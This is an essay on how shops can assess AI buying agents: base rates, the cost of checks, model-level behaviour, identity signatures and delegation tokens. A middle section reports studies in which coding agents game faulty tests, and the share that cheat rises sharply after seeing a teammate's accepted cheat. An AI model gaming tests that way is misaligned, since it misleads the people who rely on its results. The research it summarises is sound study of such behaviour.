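Legitimate and fraudulent agents are probably hard to tell apart at present, at least with checks that companies designed for people. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* says that speed used to be a warning sign because a person can't make hundreds of transactions in seconds, but an authorised agent can do so legitimately. FICO adds that normal agent behaviour has no baseline yet. Riskified's *Agentic AI* warns that browsing patterns and device data can be missing or misleading when an agent does the buying, which might leave a merchant with little more than a shipping address and a phone number.

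*AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on data that the security company Arkose Labs gathered between July and September. Arkose rated 96.8% of sessions by Instinct's agent as medium or high risk because the agent uses techniques common among attackers, but it linked none of those sessions to an attack. A risk score that is elevated for nearly every session of a harmless agent should carry almost no weight in judging that agent. Muse is also hard to assess, because it looks like an ordinary Chrome browser.

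The label can be wrong too. HUMAN Security found that 16.7% of requests using the name ChatGPT-User, which ChatGPT gives when it visits a page for a user, came from other bots. A shop that judged ChatGPT by all the traffic using that name would partly be judging those bots.

How well a shop can judge a buyer depends on the shop's tests as well as the buyer, and shops can change their tests. Agents could even become easier to judge than people. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a fraud-prevention company's report on the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales, lists two systems that let an agent prove its identity with every request. For a sale on credit, the principal's payment history matters more than the agent's browsing, and that history is still just as informative if the seller can identify the principal. But the seller often can't. Lagonsin reports that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions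 came with no verified identity.

People can be harder for an AI to assess than other AIs. For example, an AI purchasing agent might compare suppliers by their delivery logs, but receive only a two-line email from a sole trader. The agent would rightly give the email little weight and judge her mostly by the average for people like her. If she is much better than that average, she loses the order to a supplier that is easier to assess.

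### Where the base rate comes from

So far the seller has known each group's average, but AI buyers are so new a category that it may be guessing at theirs. If 2 of its first 20 AI buyers default, the observed rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to about 32%. The true rate could be low enough for the seller to accept AI orders for monitors, or too high to accept them even for chairs.

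The seller also has to choose a category. Arkose classified 7.9% of known bot sessions as legitimate, compared with 77.4% of AI agent sessions, and it linked no Muse session to an attack. The seller can therefore put the same Muse order in a category that is mostly bad, one that is mostly good, or one with no known attacks. A seller usually makes the best use of what it knows by choosing the narrowest category, but that category may contain too few past cases to give a reliable average.

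Judging a person by her individual record still means placing her in a group. Aigner and Cain asked whether a person's test score is her own characteristic or also refers to the group of people with that score. Similarly, a payment record is informative only if a seller knows how other buyers with similar records behaved. All prediction judges people by groups to some extent, so that is too simple an objection to statistical discrimination, though there are better moral ones. The seller can still be at fault for using a crude group when it could easily have used a more informative one.

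Buyers who turn up are not a random sample of their category. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) describes an employer who is right about the average productivity of two groups but doesn't know that the more productive members of one group are more likely to apply. That employer will underrate applicants from that group. With AI agents, selection could raise or lower the share of honest buyers. Forter reports that the average agent order this season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Well-off customers may have adopted agents sooner, or people may use them for bigger purchases, but thieves also like expensive goods. A shop can also distort its own sample by turning away every agent that identifies itself, because it then sees only the agents that hide what they are.

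Rates for AI agents also go out of date quickly. On Forter's network, agents placed 197 times as many orders in the week of Black Friday 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. Muse, which Meta launched in September, accounted for 53% of agent orders in the last week of November. The share of agent orders that went through a store's ordinary pages, instead of a checkout protocol for agents, rose from 15% to 80% in eleven weeks. A seller that gives thirty days' credit learns in late November who failed to pay for goods delivered in late October. By then the seller may be dealing with different agents, sent by different people.

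### Mistaken averages

People's beliefs about group averages are often wrong, even for older and more familiar categories. Bohren and colleagues call it inaccurate statistical discrimination when someone treats a group worse because of such a mistake. They demonstrated it in an experiment in which some participants, the "workers", answered a set of questions, and others, the "employers", stated the most they would pay to hire each of 20 workers. Employers saw each worker's country, gender, age and details such as favourite drinks, but not how well the worker had done on the questions. They earned more if the worker they hired had answered more questions correctly.

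Employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done slightly better on the task (the difference was not statistically significant). The researchers asked the employers what they believed and found that they expected Americans to do much worse. This mistake explained most of the gap in offers. An economist who assumed that the employers knew the true averages would instead have concluded that they disliked Americans. The researchers then told the employers the true averages and asked for offers to 10 more workers. The employers changed their offers significantly, in the direction expected from correcting their mistakes.

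Economists have often overlooked the possibility that people's beliefs about a group are inaccurate. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination from ten leading journals. Of these, 49 tested whether discrimination came from dislike or from beliefs about the group, but only 7 tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

The experiment suggests a way to examine a seller's refusal to deal with AI agents. If the seller says that too many agents default, someone can show it reliable figures on default rates. A seller that was honestly mistaken should then change its terms. One that keeps them may have another motive, or good reason to think that its own customers are different.

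Aigner and Cain thought competition should correct mistaken beliefs about a group, because employers who misjudge the group lose money to those who judge it correctly. This works better if somebody is already dealing with the group. Walmart accepts orders from Muse, so it can learn how they turn out, while a shop that refuses all agents gets no new evidence about them. Onuchic describes a model by Komiyama and Noda in which each firm hires the candidate who looks best on past data. If the firms underestimate a minority early on, they stop hiring from it and never discover their mistake. Komiyama and Noda call this "perpetual underestimation", and in their model a subsidy for trying out minority candidates reduces it. Competition probably corrects some beliefs about AI buyers, but more slowly if the shops that accept them keep those buyers' default rates secret.

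### Measured rates of fraud by agents and people

Ideally, the seller would know what share of agents' orders end in fraud or non-payment, and the share for similar orders placed by people. The published figures measure this less directly, and many come from companies that sell fraud protection.

Riskified found that visitors referred by AI chatbots were 2.3 times as risky as visitors from Google search at a large ticket seller, and 1.8 times as risky at an electronics merchant. These visitors may have been people who clicked a link in a chatbot's answer and then shopped for themselves. The figures cover only two merchants, which Riskified chose as examples from industries where it had seen higher risk.

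Arkose's 77.4% is a share of sessions, including logins and registrations as well as checkouts, and Lagonsin gives no comparable figure for people. The Forter report shows which agents buy, how much they spend and how they check out, but not how often their orders are fraudulent. Riskified's figures suggest that AI-related traffic was riskier at some merchants. None of these figures is a default rate for AI buyers, let alone one that a seller could apply to every agent.

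### When to pay for a check

A seller that doesn't trust its average can check the buyer. How much the check is worth depends on what the seller would do without it. In the monitor example, suppose the check is perfect and the default rates are 2% for human buyers and 10% for AI buyers. Without the check, the seller refuses the AI buyer and earns nothing. With it, the seller makes $100 from each of the nine in ten AI buyers who are reliable, so the check is worth up to $90. The seller would accept the human buyer without a check, so checking only prevents a 2% chance of losing $1,900 and is worth up to $38.

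If the check costs less than $38, the seller should check both buyers. If it costs between $38 and $90, the seller should check only the AI. This treats the buyers differently by label, but it is far milder than refusing the AI. Above $90, the seller should rely on the group average, accepting humans and refusing AI buyers without checking anyone. Real checks are worth less because they are sometimes wrong. One that fails 5% of reliable buyers and passes 10% of unreliable ones is worth about $67 for the AI buyer and $29 for the human.

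A perfect check is worth p × L for buyers the seller would otherwise accept and (1 − p) × G for those it would otherwise refuse. Its value is highest at the break-even point and falls as a group's reputation gets worse beyond that point. If 70% of AI buyers were unreliable, a check would be worth $30. A seller whose check cost $35 would refuse them all without checking, including the 30% who would have paid. Sellers start with a lower estimate of a reliable buyer from a distrusted group, and that buyer also has less chance to correct it.

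Onuchic describes a 2016 model by Bartoš, Bauer, Chytilová and Matějka that shows a similar pattern in hiring. Employers who reject most applicants read applications from the better-regarded group more carefully, so they miss more of the good candidates in the other group. Employers who accept most applicants read applications from the worse-regarded group more carefully, so they catch more of its weak candidates. Both habits widen the gap between the groups. The researchers' field experiments with employers and landlords were consistent with these predictions.

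The number of buyers matters because many checks have a fixed cost. If it costs $9,000 to connect a shop to a service that verifies agents, and each check is worth $90, the connection pays for itself after 100 AI orders. A shop that gets five such orders a year can reasonably refuse them, but one that gets a thousand can't justify refusing them by the cost. When agent orders grow as fast as they did in 2026, a shop can go from having too few orders to justify the connection to having enough within months.

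Some payment companies save money by checking selectively. Stripe's *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026* reports that the company's system asks for extra authentication only when a payment looks unusual, and that fraud on eligible transactions has fallen by over 30%. This probably puts the checks where they are most useful, as long as a payment doesn't count as unusual just because an agent is making it. Nearly every Instinct session would look unusual by Arkose's risk scores.

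A company that can't tell good agents from bad ones has to treat them all the same way. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports on a survey by the security company Darwinium, in which 52% of banks said they couldn't tell them apart, compared with about 40% of organisations on average. Of the respondents, 48% let legitimate agents in by default and monitored them afterwards, while 31% blocked them unless they had explicitly allowed them. Organisations lost an average of $3 million a year in revenue by blocking legitimate bots. The lost profit would be smaller, but a company could compare it with the price of a better check.

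Even so, a decision-maker may lose very little by relying on labels. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) models a boss who must promote one of two employees, Michael or Wendy, when examining their work takes effort. In one numerical example, Michael has an 80% probability of being productive and Wendy has a 60% probability. The boss does best by promoting Michael 74% of the time when the two are equally productive. If only Wendy is productive, the boss still promotes her 91% of the time. The promoted employee's productivity averages 0.90, compared with 0.92 if examining the work took no effort, so the boss has little financial reason to look more carefully.

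Michael and Wendy began with identical abilities, but Wendy makes less effort because she expects to gain less from it. In this model, unequal treatment of identical people arises only when attention is neither very easy nor very difficult to give. Making checks easier could therefore increase reliance on labels at first, and reduce it only once checking takes almost no effort.

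## What a model's name reveals about its behaviour

A seller may know which model a buyer's agent runs on, which gives it a narrower category than "AI". A model's name is still a category label, like a person's nationality, but copies of a model have more in common than most groups of people do. A language model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets in training, and every copy of a given version has the same weights. Copies therefore start each task with the same knowledge and habits, so what one copy has done is evidence about what another will do.

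### Copies often fail together

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how far copies of a model share their mistakes. They ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to a second, and scored both agents by fixed rules. When both were copies of Mistral Small, both failed on 90% of the tasks that either failed. Part of this overlap could come from hard tasks that any model might fail, but the association between the two agents' failures was significantly weaker when a different model took the second role. Using a model from another company made no further difference.

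If one copy of a shopping agent orders forty chairs for a customer who asked for four, the seller has good reason to check the next copy's order. If a Belgian customer made the same mistake, the seller would learn almost nothing about other Belgians. Likewise, when one human supplier lets down an AI purchasing agent, the agent learns very little about the next human. The nearest human equivalent to another copy is the same person on another day, so in this respect a model's record can be closer to an individual's record than to a stereotype.

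Copies don't have to be a single agent for this to hold. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, suggests that an agent with coherent goals may include more than its weights, such as its memory and context. Copies may also have separate goals, so that one copy's success or failure wouldn't matter to another. Whether copies are separate agents affects whom to hold responsible, but separate agents can still behave alike, which is enough for a seller to predict an order.

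Shared weights also concentrate risk. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misbehaviour might correlate dangerously across copies. If each of a hundred human buyers has a 2% chance of placing a faulty order, the seller can expect about two faulty orders. A hundred copies with the same average risk might place no faulty orders for months, then a hundred in one afternoon because a new page layout confuses them all. A seller might therefore cap the total value of open orders from one model, even if it would accept each order individually.

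The overlap also limits how much copies of a model can corroborate one another. According to *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), m agents whose errors have a correlation of r provide as much information as m / (1 + r(m − 1)) independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, ten copies that all approve a buyer's documents count as about 1.8 independent opinions, and adding more copies never raises that above two.

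### How much models differ

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, looked for stable differences between models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The researchers ran seven tournaments, most of them against ten classic strategies, and collected almost 32,000 decisions from models. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Defecting is more tempting when the match is likely to end, because the other player may get no chance to retaliate.

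When a match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Google's Gemini cooperated 85% of the time and OpenAI's model 88%. When the chance was 75%, Gemini cooperated 2% of the time and OpenAI's model 96%. Someone who saw only the long matches would have thought the two models behaved almost identically. In a tournament that included Anthropic's Claude, Claude cooperated 63% of the time in the round after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47% for OpenAI's model and 9% for Gemini. However, the researchers ran each tournament only once, and the models are now old.

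A larger study the next year, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. It confirmed that models differ but did not confirm that each developer's models stay the same. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation.

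OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Size probably explains some of OpenAI's fall, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Even so, someone who had learned in 2025 that OpenAI's models were trusting and Google's were ruthless would have badly misjudged several of their successors.

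One trait did seem to last, since Gemini models in both studies stopped cooperating when the game was about to end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of a ten-round game and never in round ten, when nobody could punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) also partly supports the older picture, since Gemini's "collective" strategies were less cooperative than other models' in every game.

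Evidence from outside these games suggests that a model's family name helps somewhat to predict its behaviour. According to *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), models from one family tend to have more similar opinion biases than models from different developers. In the simulated supply chains of *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), DeepSeek and GPT models performed differently in 9 of 12 conditions, and DeepSeek was steadier. The difference disappeared at the highest level of capability, so family may matter less there, at least for that task.

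A model's overall record only partly predicts how it will do at a particular task. *GENSTRAT* (2026) compared 12 models on 50 strategic games. The variation specific to a model in a particular game was about a third as large as the overall variation between models. When Llama 3.3 70B was excluded, it was about two thirds as large, though that estimate is very uncertain.

### The same model in different surroundings

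An agent's behaviour also depends on what it reads while it works. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of its copies cheated when they worked alone.

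Vaid then put agents in teams and gave them a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's dishonest submission labelled "accepted", 94% cheated. Only 4% cheated when all the work in the file was honest. All these agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating.

Acceptance had a large effect on how often agents cheated. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. When Vaid's instructions included a sentence telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team file and no such sentence.

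The influence mostly didn't spread to fresh copies. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first file was empty. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A seller who caught one of these agents cheating would therefore learn more about that agent than about another copy. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that evidence from one running copy helped predict what another would do, but evidence from the same running copy usually predicted better, sometimes by a lot.

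Cheating also depended on the task. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems, so the 94% figure does not estimate how often a shopping agent would break a rule.

The model still mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models, however, did copy cheats in a study by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. After seeing ten programs by a teammate that had learned to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its own submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did. With a different kind of cheat, the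 rate for Opus 4.7 was 19%. The two studies used different Claude versions and different cheats, so they don't contradict each other, but together they make the name "Claude" a poor predictor of whether a model will copy a cheat.

The teammate in that experiment was an open model that Hu and colleagues had fine-tuned, or trained further. They gave it documents about testing software and then rewarded it for passing tests that it could cheat on. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, and the result may keep the original name while behaving quite differently.

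Whoever deploys an agent also chooses its tools and its system prompt, the standing instructions it gets before a task. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) reports that the effect of showing agents the payoffs in a game depends on the model and on whether the prompt assigns a role. Much smaller changes to a prompt can also matter. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), four copies of a model called Sol chose whether to participate in a group. In one condition, their prompts differed only in a number from 1 to 4, and the copies participated in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups respectively.

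### False names

An agent may not run on the model it names, and asking it is not a reliable check. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three other models the instruction "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI," which made the models' answers about their identity much less reliable. Software that tries to recognise a model by its writing style was right only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, at telling a model from a compressed, cheaper version of itself.

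Some companies that resell access to models appear to substitute one for another. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular unofficial resellers. They used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to a set of questions with the known answers of many models. Eleven of the 24 services failed the test. At two of the resellers, for instance, the model sold as GPT-5 more closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. A mismatch doesn't prove which model is running or that the reseller meant to deceive anyone.

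The method did well on cases where Zhang and colleagues knew the right answer. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. If one agent in ten gave a false name, 78% of the agents that failed this test would be impostors, as would about 0.6% of those that passed.

The right name doesn't guarantee the usual behaviour, however. The fingerprints of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, though one match was loose. Yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The researchers couldn't determine why.

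Checking a model's name has since become very cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from short lists of items such as numbers or colours, because models differ in which items they tend to choose. They ask five such questions fifty times each and compare the answers with a stored sample from the genuine model. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents per run.

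This works better for a company checking its model supplier than for a shop checking a buyer. A shopping agent may have no reason to answer 250 questions about colours, and its own instructions can make it fail the test even if it is honest. When Miao and colleagues told DeepSeek Flash to answer in lowercase or in a particular data format, it failed at least 99% of the time, even though it was the genuine model. A dishonest reseller could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

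Cai and colleagues see more promise in processors with a sealed area that can prove which model is running. In their test, this slowed a busy service by less than 3%. But the company running the model has to offer such proof, and its customers have to trust the maker of the hardware.

### When a model's record is a track record

The table compares three labels by how narrowly each predicts cooperation.

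| What the seller knows | Cooperation rates in Affonso's study | What could still change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The counterpart is an AI | 1.5% to 71.5% | Developer, version, instructions and surroundings |
| The model family | OpenAI 1.5% to 53.7%, Google 8.3% to 56.8%, Anthropic 39.3% to 71.5% | Version, instructions and surroundings |
| The exact version and its configuration | One rate, such as 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 | Surroundings, such as what teammates do |

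The label "AI" alone gives a seller no good reason to expect more or less cooperation than from a human. Affonso notes that people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma, which is near the middle of the range for models.

An exact version can have something close to a track record. Suppose a shop has handled 400 orders from one version of a shopping agent, and customers disputed two of them as unauthorised. That 0.5% rate is good evidence about the next order from the same agent, even if the customer is new. It is weaker evidence about another company's agent that runs on the same model with different instructions, and almost no evidence about whether the customer will pay in thirty days. If the developer releases a new version, the shop should treat the old rate as a first guess and revise it quickly as new orders come in.

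The shop also needs a reason to believe the name. Suppose one in six orders under the name comes from an impostor, about the share of ChatGPT requests that are false. If 2% of the genuine agents' orders and 30% of the impostors' go wrong, then 6.7% of all orders under the name go wrong. That is above the 5% limit for the computer monitors, so a shop that can't tell the two groups apart would refuse the genuine agents as well.

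A seller is stereotyping if it refuses every Google model because Gemini defected in Payne and Alloui-Cros's short matches. This applies a finding about one version in one game to other versions doing other work. Even an accurate record for the exact version becomes a stereotype if the seller ignores how the particular agent has behaved, which is usually better evidence.

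## What credentials and track records prove

A seller that wants to judge a particular agent, and not just the model it runs on, needs evidence about that agent. A counterpart, whether human or AI, can prove five different things, and people often mistake proof of one for proof of another.

| What the counterpart proves | An AI buyer's evidence | A human buyer's evidence | What can still go wrong |
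|---|---|---|---|
| Which software or person it is | Proof from sealed hardware that a certain model is running | A passport | The model has bad instructions, or the person is a thief |
| Who operates or employs it | A signature made with the operator's key | A staff badge | The company is a fraud, or somebody stole the key or badge |
| For whom it acts | A customer's signed statement naming the agent | A letter from an employer | The customer can't pay |
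| What it may do | A limit of $1,500 on office furniture | A purchasing manager's spending limit | It buys the wrong chairs for $1,400 |
| How it has behaved | 400 orders with two disputes | Ten years of paid invoices | The next order is the exception |

Credentials and track records don't prove what the counterpart intends now. A purchasing manager with a passport, a badge, a letter and a clean record can still decide to steal. An AI agent's behaviour can also change within one task, as it did in Vaid's experiments, while its identity and permissions stay the same.

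*IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Chan, Kolt and colleagues, proposes keeping such facts together by giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up linked information such as safety certificates or past incidents. The paper compares this with aircraft, where an identifier picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to what is known about other 747s. A seller could then see whether a complaint was about this agent or about another copy of the model. An ID's usefulness depends on the information linked to it, though, and deployers have little reason to report their own agents' failures unless somebody makes them.

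### One order, from signature to decision

Suppose a dental practice asks its AI agent, run by a fictional company called Larkspur, to buy four chairs at $250 each, with thirty days to pay. The furniture seller has never heard of the practice or Larkspur.

The seller can begin with the request that the agent sends to the website. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a program sign its requests, as part of a proposal called Web Bot Auth. Larkspur would keep a private key secret and publish a matching public key. Anyone with the public key could then check that a signature was made by someone with the private key.

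*Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the steps. The agent adds three fields to its request: the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and a pointer to where Larkspur publishes its key. The seller's system fetches the key from Larkspur's domain and checks the signature against it. It also checks that the agent signed the request for this shop's domain and that the signature hasn't expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check for reused signatures.

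The signature must cover the shop's domain, but the designers made signing a message's contents, such as an order, optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. If a faulty system between the agent and the shop changed an order from four chairs to forty, a signature that covered only the domain would still be valid. The seller should insist that the agent also sign a digest of the contents, a short code that changes if the order changes.

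The seller now knows that the request came from someone who controls Larkspur's key, but not whether Larkspur is honest. Anybody, including a fraudster, can register a domain, publish a key there and pass the check. To learn about Larkspur, the seller needs evidence from outside the protocol, such as a contract, a company register or its own records of Larkspur's earlier orders. The seller must also allow for theft, since Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key. Larkspur can only remove the key from its directory, and each website keeps accepting it until that site refreshes its copy.

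Signatures work well against impostors who use another agent's name, because an impostor can copy the name but not the key. However, this depends on the genuine agent signing nearly all its requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Meta began signing for Muse around 12 October 2026 without announcing it, and that few of Muse's requests carry a signature.

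How much a shop can infer from a missing signature depends heavily on how often the genuine agent signs its requests. Suppose one in six requests under an agent's name comes from an impostor, and impostors never have a valid signature. If the genuine agent signs 5% of its requests, a missing signature raises the chance of an impostor only from 16.7% to 17.4%. If it signs 95%, the chance rises to 80%. A shop that treats every unsigned Muse request as fake today would mostly turn away real customers.

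The seller next checks whether the dental practice sent the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by South, Marro and colleagues, proposes a method that uses three digital documents called tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token connects the two and states what the user allows. The practice's delegation token might permit Larkspur's agent to spend up to $1,500 on office furniture before Friday. The seller checks who signed it, whether it names this agent, whether four chairs fall within its terms, and whether it has expired or the practice has cancelled it.

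South and colleagues build on OAuth, the standard behind many of the buttons that let one app use an account at another without the password. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group responsible for OAuth is examining whether some of its old assumptions hold when software acts with less human involvement. One weakness is that a thief may be able to use a copied token. In *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures*, Bormann (2026) proposes tying a token to a key that the rightful program holds, so that a copy is useless without the key. This is an individual proposal with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

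Suppose the seller runs none of these checks, 12% of such orders are ones the principal never wanted, and 10% of the rest go unpaid. About 21% of orders then go wrong, just above the 20% limit for chairs. If checking delegated authority cuts the unwanted orders to 2%, about 12% go wrong and the seller should accept.

If the practice were buying the computer monitors, where the limit is 5%, the seller should still refuse. The delegation token contains no information about whether the practice can pay. If a bank's confirmation divided the odds of non-payment by four, the total would fall to about 4.6%, just under the limit. The seller could also ask for a deposit.

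Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, recommends that public services and established businesses follow a similar sequence. He adds limits that don't depend on the agent's evidence, such as a spending cap and checking with the person again before anything unusual or irreversible. The service sends the person a receipt after a successful order. If a check fails, it refuses and explains why, so an honest buyer can often supply whatever was missing.

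### Whether identity is the wrong thing to check

*Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues that websites are building a system that can establish who a visitor is but not whether to admit them. This is true of any single credential. As Cloudflare (2026) put it, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." Some companies that sell agent services blur the difference between identity and intent. Browserbase, which supplies web browsers for AI agents, wrote that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. The signature proves only that Browserbase made that assertion.

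Still, nobody has a test for intent that could replace identity. Zitadel, a company that sells identity software, says a credential carries permission but not intent, and that a system should check whether this user delegated this action, for this purpose, at this moment. Most of that is about delegation, which a well-made token can prove, but the purpose is harder to check. A token can limit the agent to buying office furniture, but it can't show that the practice wants the chairs for its waiting room and won't resell them and disappear.

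Being identifiable can also give a counterpart a reason to be honest, though it doesn't reveal the counterpart's intentions. Suppose Larkspur earns $5 on each order and expects to place another thousand with this seller. If the seller can recognise Larkspur by its signature and would ban it for cheating, Larkspur stands to lose $5,000 in future earnings by stealing $800 worth of chairs. An unknown program that will never return has no such earnings to lose. This incentive doesn't protect the seller from a confused or hijacked agent, so the seller still needs the spending cap.

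An agent's conduct reveals more about its intent than a signature does. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* describes Cloudflare's tool Precursor, which follows a visitor through the whole session instead of checking once at the start. Such a tool might notice an agent that logs in properly and then tries forty gift-card numbers. But it needs a baseline for normal agent behaviour, and FICO says nobody has one yet.

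A shop can give agents partial access, so Reyzelman's door metaphor is also a little misleading. The shop can let an unknown agent read prices, let a signed one fill a basket, and ask the customer to confirm before it ships anything on credit.

### Acting against one user instead of the whole agent

Thousands of customers may share one personal agent, such as Muse, so a shop that sees only the agent's signature can't tell a customer who keeps disputing genuine orders from the rest. Cloudflare has pointed out that blocking the source of an attack, the usual response, could shut out every honest user of the same platform.

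According to Rijo, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) sets a rule that the relationship between users and sites, and everyone's security duties, must survive when an agent acts between user and site. A site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who comes through an agent, just as it would one who visits directly. The agent and its operator must be accountable too, because an agent can do things that no user could. The post also sets out a four-level scale of user identity.

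In *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, Lee describes one tool for this, the Hashed User ID. Cloudflare uses a cryptographic function to turn the username a customer enters on a site into a code. The same username on the same site always gives the same code, so the site can follow what one account does and block it. Cloudflare says it doesn't log or store the username. The code is different on every site, so sites can't use it to share information about a customer.

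Suppose 1,000 of a shop's customers use Muse and four of them abuse the shop's returns policy. If the shop blocks Muse, it loses the 996 honest customers too, which it could avoid by blocking only the four abusers' Hashed User IDs. Once a shop can block individual users, it has a much weaker case for refusing everyone who uses the agent.

The tool can't cover guest checkouts, which have no username to turn into a code. A blocked customer may also open another account, although Lee argues that creating credible new accounts is much harder than switching internet addresses. Because each code works on only one site, the next shop can't use it to recognize the four abusers. This is good for privacy, but that shop has to identify them itself.

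Cloudflare has an interest in how agents are identified. It helped write Web Bot Auth, sells bot management, and decides which agents its directory lists as verified. Rijo notes that another control lets sites block agents only on pages with advertisements, which protects income rather than security. The company has also announced a coalition to take agent identity to the standards bodies, but hasn't named the members. These interests are a reason to want identifiers that don't require buying Cloudflare's service, though they don't make the Hashed User ID a bad idea.

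### Asking humans to prove they are human

Some proposals put the burden of proof on people. *Personhood credentials*, a 2024 paper by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, describes a digital credential that lets someone show a website she is a real person without revealing which person. An issuer, perhaps a government, checks that she exists and hasn't already had a credential from it. She then has a separate pseudonym on each website. Websites can't link her pseudonyms, but a website that bans her will recognise her if she tries to come back.

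This credential lets a website check the category label "human", and each issuer gives each person only one. That limit is useful to a ticket seller that allows four seats per person, or to a forum worried about one person with ten thousand accounts. The credential doesn't show whom its holder works for, what she may buy or whether she pays her bills.

The credential need not exclude AI agents. Adler and colleagues suggest that a person could use one to vouch for an agent acting for her, showing the website's operators that the agent has a real person behind it. Agents with a willing human could then use any website that accepts this. A website that requires the human to be present effectively bans agents, and also shuts out people who have no documents or distrust the issuer.

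*Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) reports that Cloudflare and browser makers are developing a protocol to verify legitimate visits by both humans and AI agents. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* notes that once a system for anonymous proofs exists, websites could ask for more, such as proof that the visitor has a Google account.

### Whether individual evidence displaces the label

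In theory, good evidence about an individual should make the label matter less. Economists have tested this with human strangers.

In *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy* (2020), Ruomeng Cui, Jun Li and Dennis Zhang report four field experiments on Airbnb. They sent requests to 1,801 hosts from fictitious guests, some with names that Americans associate with white people and others with names associated with African Americans. When guests had no reviews, hosts accepted those with African American-sounding names 19.2 percentage points less often. When each guest had one positive review, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

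Who supplied the information mattered a great deal. Guests' own descriptions of themselves as tidy and friendly didn't reduce the gap, but a review that wasn't positive did, and so did a blank one. Even a blank review suggests that the guest has stayed somewhere before and that another host had the chance to complain. An agent that describes itself as trustworthy is like the guest who claims to be tidy, while a record of completed orders from another shop is more like a review.

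The result doesn't show that the hosts lost their prejudices. Hosts could only accept or refuse, so a review may have made both guests good enough to accept even if a host thought less of one of them. Acceptance is still valuable to a guest who needs a room.

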